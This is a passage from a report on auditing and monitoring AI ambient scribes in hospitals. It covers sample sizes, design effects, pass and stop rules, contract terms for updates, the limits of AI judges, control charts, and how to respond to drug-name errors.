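Here m is the number of notes per clinician, and ρ is the correlation between notes by the same clinician. A correlation of 0 means a clinician's notes are no more alike than notes by different clinicians. With 12 notes per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55. The 356 notes then count as about 230 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.84% to 1.3%, or about 98 affected notes in 7,545.

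The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. The hospital can't tell from a clean sample how errors cluster, so it should estimate the correlation from more common errors or from silent running, and calculate the bound for several values. With a correlation of 0.01 the bound would be 0.94%, and with 0.10 it would be 1.8%.

Clustering can be much stronger than in this example. Fox and colleagues verified 10.5% of the candidate errors they checked, and they report a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 12.1%. That is about twice as wide as the interval would be if every candidate were independent (9.7% to 11.3%), so their 5,898 candidates provided about as much information as 1,400 independent ones.

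Checking more notes from the same few clinicians soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.05, one clinician's notes count for at most 20 independent notes (1/0.05), however many the auditors read. The neurology pilot in the previous section has 12 scribe users during supervised use, so its notes could count for at most 240, and the bound could not fall below 1.25%. Its planned 288 notes count as about 134, which gives a bound of 2.2%. The same number of notes from 36 clinicians would count as about 213, which gives a bound of 1.4%. A hospital with a fixed audit budget should therefore recruit more clinicians and check fewer notes from each.

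### Scaling up to a whole hospital

A low error rate in a pilot can still mean many affected notes after rollout. If 300 clinicians each write 20 notes a day for 220 days a year, they produce 1.32 million notes annually. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 1,320 notes a year would be affected, or six every working day. A non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points could allow 26,400 more affected notes a year than before.

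| Grave error rate to rule out | Clean notes needed, if independent | Audit time at 45 minutes a note | Affected notes a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 225 hours | 13,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,250 hours | 1,320 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 22,500 hours | 132 |

Most affected notes won't injure anyone, but a hospital that considers 1,320 grave errors a year unacceptable can't rule out that many with a pilot of a few hundred notes. NHS England limits pilots to four months, so a hospital can't simply run one for longer.

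Hospitals can pool their results. GOSH DRIVE, Great Ormond Street Hospital's digital research unit, ran the nine-site London evaluation. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (GOSH DRIVE, 2026) criticises fragmented local pilots because they often lack statistical power. The supplier switched off updates at every site during the evaluation, so all the sites tested the same version. If ten hospitals each checked 300 notes produced by the same version, using the same rubric, they would have a pooled sample of 3,000. They should still report each site separately, because errors caused by bad microphones at one hospital could go unnoticed in the pooled results.

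Staged recordings are another way to get more information from fewer checks. Suppose 1 consultation in 100 includes a change to a high-risk drug. A random sample of 300 notes would contain about three such changes, but staff could stage and record 300. If the scribe gets all 300 right, its error rate on these passages is probably below 1%, which means such errors would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 consultations overall. This estimate applies only to the danger that staff tested, and only if the staged speech is as difficult as real speech.

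### Minimum samples for patient groups

A system can pass on its overall average while producing unsafe notes for one group of patients. The Davis physicians checked only four obstetric notes. Under the exact formula, which is better than 3/n for samples this small, even four clean notes would be compatible with errors in up to 53% of all obstetric notes. The physicians who wrote the pilot's 26 ear, nose and throat notes judged all of them clean, but the upper bound is still 11%.

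A random sample rarely includes enough patients from small groups. If 5% of consultations have an interpreter, a random sample of 300 notes will include about 15 from those consultations. The hospital should choose the groups from its hazard log, set a minimum number of notes for each, and take extra notes from the smaller ones. When it calculates the overall error rate, it must give notes from the oversampled groups less weight, or those groups will count for too much.

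With 100 notes per group and a limit of seven affected notes, a group with a true error rate of 12% would fail more than nine times in ten, and a group with a rate of 3% would fail about once in 100. But a group with a rate of 6%, twice the ordinary rate, would usually pass. Detecting a difference that small takes several hundred notes, so a hospital might use a sample that large only for the group it is most worried about.

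Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the scribe is safe for all ten groups tested, but each group has a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%. When a group fails, the hospital should stop using the scribe for those patients and check more notes, but it doesn't have to reject the product for everyone.

CHAI suggests that a gap in word error rate of more than 10 percentage points between patient groups should lead to a fix and a new test, and that a gap of more than 15 points should pause expansion to the affected patients. The 17-point gap between Black and White patients that Zolnoori and colleagues found with Amazon's general recogniser would exceed both thresholds. These thresholds are useful early warnings, but a small gap doesn't prove that a group is safe, because word error rate is a poor guide to harm.

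### When to stop a pilot early

A pilot needs a rule for responding to a single grave error, because a patient could die if the hospital waits for a second. If one occurs in 300 notes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54, but the case proves that such an error can get past the recogniser, the language model and the clinician. The hospital should suspend the scribe that day, correct the record, check on the patient and look for other notes with the same fault.

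CHAI uses a broader trigger, calling for a safety review after any error in a finalised note that could cause moderate to severe harm. This trigger is reasonable for a review but too sensitive for a suspension. If 3% of finalised notes had such an error, a 300-note audit would meet the trigger about nine times.

A hospital can reasonably pause a scribe for a few days after a single grave error, because software can repeat the same fault in hundreds of notes and clinicians can go back to their usual method in the meantime. Rejecting the scribe after one such error is harder to justify, since clinicians also make grave errors and the scribe may make fewer. The auditors should also look for grave errors in the comparison group, so that the hospital can judge the scribe's error against its ordinary notes.

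The hospital can resume use once it has found the cause, changed the set-up and replayed similar recordings without a failure. The count of clean notes then restarts from zero, because the earlier notes came from a different set-up. The hospital should allow only one restart. A scribe with a grave error rate of 1 in 1,000 notes has a 30% chance of getting through 1,200 notes without one, and a second attempt raises its chance of doing so at least once to 51%.

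Less serious errors need a numerical rule, but checking the results repeatedly makes false positives more likely. If a hospital runs an ordinary 5% significance test at five points during a pilot, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14%. Abridge's *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* describes how the company compares a new version of its scribe with the current one using sequential tests, which control the false positive rate even if the comparison stops early.

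A hospital without a statistician can use a simpler rule that lets it stop the test early for bad results but not pass a scribe early for good ones. The thresholds for stopping are set high enough that an acceptable scribe would rarely reach them. The rule is stricter about passing early because a false alarm causes a delay of a few days, whereas a hospital misled by a lucky first month could put an unsafe scribe in every clinic.

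### Illustrative pass marks for one hospital

The numbers below are invented for the hospital with 300 clinicians. Auditors check 12 signed notes from each of 100 scribe users and 100 clinicians who write notes as usual, which makes 1,200 notes per group. About 3% of the hospital's current notes have a clinically significant error. A real hospital should choose its own limits with its clinical safety officer, a statistician and patients.

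| What the hospital measures | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave errors in staged recordings | 300 passages for each danger | None in the drafts | One: no use with patients until the supplier fixes it |
| Clinically significant errors in drafts | 1,200 drafts | No more than 120 affected (10%) | 18 affected in the first 100 |
| Grave errors in signed notes | 1,200 notes | None since the last fix | One: suspend the scribe the same day |
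| Clinically significant errors in signed notes | 1,200 notes | No more than 40 affected (3.3%) | 5 affected in the first 50, 8 in the first 100 or 12 in the first 200 |
| Increase over usual notes | 1,200 notes in each group | Upper bound below 2 percentage points | None before the full sample |
| Each patient group in the hazard log | 100 notes | No grave errors and no more than 7 affected notes | An eighth affected note: stop use for that group |

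With a design effect of 1.55, the 1,200 notes are equivalent to 774 independent notes. If 40 notes are affected, the most the limit allows, the upper bound on the true rate is about 4.6%. A scribe with a true rate of 3% has only a 1% to 2% chance of reaching any given early threshold for signed notes, or somewhat more if the errors cluster. A scribe exactly as good as current practice has about a three-in-four chance of passing the 2-point margin.

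The limit on errors in drafts is needed because clinicians in the pilot may review notes more carefully than clinicians will after rollout. They might correct nearly every error in very poor drafts, and the signed notes would then pass.

The full audit covers 2,400 notes and takes 1,800 hours, which is about four full-time auditors for 12 weeks. Even if the auditors found no grave errors in 1,200 signed notes, the upper bound on the rate of notes with such errors would be about 0.4%, or roughly 5,100 notes a year across the hospital. The staged recordings can lower that bound for the dangers the hospital has thought of, but it has to keep checking notes after the pilot ends to look for others.

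## Monitoring after rollout and when to withdraw a system

A pilot tests one version of the software with one group of clinicians for a few months. After approval, the supplier can replace the recogniser or the language model, clinicians can start reading drafts less closely, and departments with different patients and drug names can start using the system.

### What changes after approval

Suppliers change their products for many reasons, including cost. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe seven versions of Hyperscribe, a scribe made by the US company Canvas Medical, where several of them work. They ran each version on 823 cases and scored the notes against criteria that clinicians had written. Four versions with different prompts and output formats had median scores of 83% to 84%. Newer language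 models raised the median to about 95%. The company then moved the simpler steps to smaller models, which cut costs by an estimated 20% to 30% and left the median unchanged. But a version that confused two drug names in one note in 200 could have the same median as one that never did, so the median is a poor check for rare errors.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, studied a scribe update at UCSF, where they say suppliers often change scribes without notice. They compared rheumatology drafts, and clinicians' edits to them, from the 60 days before and after a known model change. The new drafts were shorter and better organised, and clinicians spent less effort restructuring them. Many rheumatologists also found the medication details more precise. The update was probably an improvement, but the team measured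 changes in the text rather than errors, and a shorter draft can leave out more.

A hospital may not be able to tell which version of the software produced a note. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three products they audited, so they could record only the date of each note.

### What the contract should require

NHS England and the MHRA tell boards to secure rights over model updates but leave the terms to each hospital. A workable contract would include:

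- a version number on every draft, which changes whenever the supplier alters the recogniser, language model, prompts or standard templates
- 30 days' notice of any such change, and of new features or changes to audio storage, with an exception for urgent security fixes
- access to the new version in a test system during those 30 days
- the right to refuse an update that fails the hospital's tests, and to return to the previous version for 90 days after accepting one
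- access to audio, transcripts and drafts for audits, and permission to share the results with other hospitals
- the right to leave without penalty if the product fails an agreed safety limit

The supplier in the nine-site London evaluation switched off updates at every site, so a temporary freeze is possible, though suppliers may object that running several versions at once is expensive. Retesting can be fairly cheap once a test set exists. Shah and colleagues spent about $3,600 per version on computing, after clinicians had put 919 hours into the scoring criteria.

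The hospital should replay its test recordings through the old and new versions and have clinicians grade the drafts without knowing which version produced them. It should permanently withhold some recordings from the supplier. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues point out in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) that a sealed test set stops being independent once its results guide revisions. If the hospital sends the supplier a recording that produced "clonazepam" for "clobazam", it can later use that recording to check whether the fault has returned, but no longer as a fair test of drug names in general. A version that passes should go to a few clinicians first, with extra audits, because the test recordings will not contain every problem.

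Changes made by the hospital need the same checks as changes made by the supplier. A new template can cause omissions even if the supplier has changed nothing, and a new department needs its own replay test and audit before it starts using the system.

### What each source of warning misses

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides monitoring between developers, who track the software's stability, and hospitals, which check that it is safe in their clinics. That division is risky for an ordinary scribe because its supplier has few legal duties after the sale. NHS England tells hospitals to collect and analyse data independently of the manufacturer and compare the supplier's figures with what they observe.

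*Who audits the AI scribe?* (Fairweather, 2026) points out that nobody has specified how many AI-drafted notes to check, how often, against what reference or to what limit. Conventional audits of notes mostly check whether an entry is dated, attributed and legible and includes a plan, so a note that has lost the "no" from "no chest pain" would pass.

| Source of warning | What it can reveal | What it misses |
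|---|---|---|
| Random audits against audio | The error rate in drafts and signed notes, including omissions | Rare errors and problems in small departments |
| Clinicians' edits | A sudden change in the drafts or in how clinicians review them | Errors that nobody corrected |
| User feedback | New kinds of error, sometimes with enough detail to find the cause | Errors that users did not notice or report |
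| Incident reports | Injuries and near misses | Harm that nobody traced to the note |
| Patient corrections | Wrong histories, sides and plans | Technical errors, and notes that patients do not read |
| Automated checks | Added or altered content, across every note | Most omissions |

Only random audits against audio can estimate how many errors remain, so the hospital has to keep some recordings. For clinicians without an audit team, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests writing a brief independent note for about one encounter in 20 before looking at the AI draft, so that the draft can't influence what they write. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, this takes a few minutes a day. The note still depends on the clinician's memory, so it cannot replace the audio.

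Clinicians make many edits to AI-drafted notes, but the number of edits does not show how many errors the drafts contained, because some edits change text that was already correct. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* sorted 713 edits in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. Tests and procedures were involved in 40.0% of the edits and medication in 27.3%. One edit corrected a dangerous error by changing "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug). Another changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", which added a specialist's detail to a correct statement. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians also edit for legal and billing reasons, and that some use the scribe only for the sections they trust.

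A fall in edits can mean that the drafts have improved or that clinicians have stopped checking them. Suppose 10% of drafts contain one clinically significant error each and clinicians correct 70% of these errors. They then correct 7% of notes and sign 3% with an error still in them. A few months later, they correct only 3.5% of notes. If an update has halved the errors in drafts, 1.5% of signed notes contain an error. If the drafts are the same and clinicians catch half as many errors, 6.5% of signed notes contain one. The edit log is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an audit.

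A hospital can make incident reports and patient corrections more useful by asking on the incident form whether speech recognition produced any note involved in the event, and by telling patients in clinic letters whom to contact about a mistake. Neither source will give an error rate, but one patient's report of a wrong drug can lead the hospital to hundreds of similar notes.

### User feedback and silence

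The largest published analysis of users' comments about scribe errors comes from UCSF. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, examined 50,123 outpatient encounters in which 470 physicians used Abridge between June 2024 and October 2025. Physicians could type a comment about each note in the app, and did so for 467 encounters (0.93%). The comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151 of them.

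Dai and colleagues used software to group the comments by topic and set aside 77 that did not concern safety. Of the remaining 390, 72 (18.5%) were about medication errors, such as misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague tapering instructions. Another 9.5% were about statements attributed to the wrong person, or similar mix-ups. Sleep medicine comments made up 17.2%, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. The percentages therefore describe what a few physicians chose to write about, and do not show that 18.5% of the scribe's errors involved medication or that it was unusually bad at sleep medicine.

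The other 415 physicians wrote no comments, but their notes may still have been unsafe. Dai and colleagues note that physicians may correct an error without reporting it, and nobody can report an error they have not noticed. In the UC Davis pilot, 5.3% of drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, the UCSF encounters would have produced about 2,700 such drafts, nearly six times the number of comments of any kind. The true number could be quite different because the hospitals and users were different, but the estimate shows that a low comment rate is weak evidence of safety.

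The number of error reports can fall as the danger to patients grows. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain a wrong dose, and clinicians notice and correct 600 of them but report only one in 100 of those corrections. The hospital receives six reports, and 400 wrong doses enter the record. If clinicians become less attentive and correct only 300, the hospital receives three reports and 700 wrong doses enter the record.

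Feedback is still worth collecting because a single comment can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. A Hyperscribe user reported that a note had recorded the psychiatric history of a patient's father as her own. Shah and colleagues traced this to vague instructions about speakers in the prompt, then rewrote the prompt and switched to a speech recogniser that was better at telling speakers apart. They also report that errors made up 79% of comments in September and 30% in December. The fixes may well have helped, but there were only 107 comments, and dissatisfied users may have stopped commenting.

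### AI judges and missing facts

An AI judge is a language model that grades another system's output against written criteria. It can read every note a hospital produces, which no team of auditors could do. But Fox and colleagues found that simple judges detect added or altered content far better than omissions.

Omissions are probably harder for judges to detect because nothing in the note prompts them to look for a missing allergy, whereas they can check an invented one against the transcript. When yes-or-no judges were told to check for completeness, they flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes. Asking the same question eight times and letting software rewrite the prompt did not solve the problem either. Omissions were hardest to detect when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the assessment mentioned a finding that was missing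 from the examination section.

Listing the transcript's facts first helps, but the better of the two methods that did this still caught only 37% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. These results may understate what a more expensive judge can do. Most of the judges ran without extended reasoning, and one from a different model family flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 4% of complete ones. Ellis and colleagues' judge has an easier task because it compares single utterances, where a missing word is easier to spot than a missing fact in a whole note.

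Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an omission. The better fact-listing method would flag 37 of those and 56 of the other 900. Reviewers would check 93 drafts to find 37 with omissions, and would miss the other 63. The same method could be more useful for spotting trends. If the share of drafts with an omission doubled from 10% to 20%, the share flagged would rise from 9.3% to 12.3%, an obvious change across tens of thousands of notes.

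An update to the judge by its supplier can also change the flag rate. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest regularly having the judge score a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already graded. If those scores change, the judge has changed. They also want clinicians to review a random sample of new notes that the judge passed, without seeing its verdict. Otherwise the judge's mistakes stay hidden, because it refers only the problems it detects.

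Like a human reviewer, a judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss the few that are unsafe. If clinicians rate 5 notes in 100 unsafe, a judge that passes all 100 agrees with them 95% of the time. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a system for children's care in which judges given a pass-or-fail instruction passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

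The risk is greater if anyone uses the judge's scores to improve the scribe. If the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up, a template that drops "go to A&E if the chest pain returns" can still get the top score, and the hospital may then choose that template for everyone. A buyer should ask whether the supplier tunes its scribe with the same judge that produces its quality figures.

### A control chart for audited notes

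A control chart helps a hospital distinguish a real rise in errors from ordinary variation. Take the invented hospital with 300 clinicians and about 110,000 notes a month. Each month, auditors compare 200 randomly chosen drafts with the audio, one each from 200 different clinicians so that no one person's notes dominate. In the past, 5% of drafts had a clinically significant error. The expected number of affected drafts and the usual upper limit, three standard deviations above it, are:

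Expected number = 200 × 0.05 = 10

Upper limit = 10 + 3 × √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 19.2

A month with 20 or more affected drafts raises an alarm. If the true rate stays at 5%, chance alone produces such a month about once in 30 years.

The chart is slow to detect even a large deterioration. If an update doubles the error rate to 10%, auditors should expect 20 affected drafts a month, but the chance of finding at least 20 in the first month is only 53%. The chance of reaching that count in at least one month rises to 78% by the second month and 90% by the third. Each month of delay means about 5,500 more affected drafts than at the old error rate. A month without an alarm is weak evidence that an update was safe, so the hospital should audit extra notes immediately after each update.

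A running total can help the hospital detect the change sooner. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend cumulative-sum charts, which add up excesses too small to reach a monthly limit. In this example, the hospital could subtract 14 from each month's count, add the result to the previous total, and reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. A total of 6 or more would trigger an alarm. Counts of 16, 17 and 17 are all below the monthly limit of 20, but they bring the total to 2, 5 and then 8, which triggers the alarm in the third month. This rule raises the chance of detecting a doubled rate by the second month from 78% to 88%, but produces a false alarm about once in 20 years.

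Neither chart reliably detects a high error rate in a small department. If a newly added stroke clinic produces 5% of the hospital's notes and 20% of its drafts have an error, the expected monthly count rises only from 10 to 11.5. The clinic needs its own sample until there are enough results to judge it separately.

The hospital should chart errors in signed notes separately from errors in drafts, because the draft chart cannot show whether clinicians are reviewing less carefully. The definition of an error and the auditors' instructions must stay the same from month to month. Otherwise, a change in how errors are counted could be mistaken for a new software fault. Auditing 200 notes a month at 45 minutes each takes 150 hours, or about one full-time post.

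### Responding to an alarm

The hospital should decide in advance which results require investigation and which require suspension. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds for laboratory software, with a rollback plan for every update. In the 200-note audit, 17 to 19 affected drafts could lead to an audit of another 200 notes within two weeks, and 20 or more could lead to restrictions on use. If a signed note contains even one grave error, the hospital should suspend the affected use the same day, as it would in a pilot, whatever the chart shows.

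Suppose that, six weeks after an update, auditors find three epilepsy notes with "clonazepam" where the doctor said "clobazam". The hospital should first restrict use of the scribe. If the fault seems confined to drug names, the hospital can stop using the scribe in neurology and other clinics that prescribe these drugs. If nobody knows how far the fault extends, the hospital should stop using it everywhere. Clinicians will need another way to write notes that day, so the hospital has to keep its dictation system and old templates working. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that switching off an automated judge that blocks unsafe drafts may remove a safeguard, so the hospital needs to test the fallback beforehand.

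Next, the hospital should ask the supplier to restore the previous version and replay the epilepsy recordings through it. If the old version gets the names right, the update probably caused the fault. If it also gets them wrong, the fault may predate the update, and the search for affected notes has to go back further.

Restoring the old version does not correct notes that clinicians have already signed. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the people who use a scribe responsible for keeping the patient's record correct. Staff can use version numbers to list every note the faulty version produced, then search those notes for "clonazepam" and compare each result with the patient's prescriptions, starting with patients who are due a new one. A pharmacist could check a few hundred notes this way in a day or two.

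Omissions are much harder to find because there is no word to search for. If the hospital still has the audio, it can run the recordings through the previous version and compare the two drafts. If it deletes audio after 30 days, it can no longer check the first two weeks of this six-week fault, and staff may have to ask clinicians and patients what they remember.

Staff should correct each note with a dated amendment that leaves the original wording visible, so that later readers can understand why someone prescribed the wrong drug. They also need to correct the wrong drug name wherever it has been copied, which may include a letter to the GP, a medication list, clinical codes and another language model's summary. Anyone who received the letter needs a new one that clearly states what has changed.

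The hospital should tell patients whose notes had a clinically significant error, even if they seem unharmed. They may have already acted on a letter containing the error, and only they can check the tablets they have at home. The message should give the wrong entry, the correct one and a number to call. Anyone who may have taken the wrong drug needs a phone call that day rather than a letter. Staff should also report the fault to the supplier and through the incident reporting system, since other hospitals may be using the same version.

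Before the scribe returns to use, it should pass the full test set and new recordings that test for the fault and that the supplier has not heard. A few clinicians can then use it while the hospital audits their notes more heavily, as in the pilot. A hospital should withdraw the product permanently if a serious fault returns after a fix, if the error rate in signed notes stays above the agreed limit, or if the supplier will not identify its versions or allow audits. Before withdrawing it, the hospital should compare the error rate with that of notes written without the scribe, since clinicians will go back to writing those. It should also export the drafts, version history and any recordings under investigation before closing the account, since the supplier may delete them when the contract ends.
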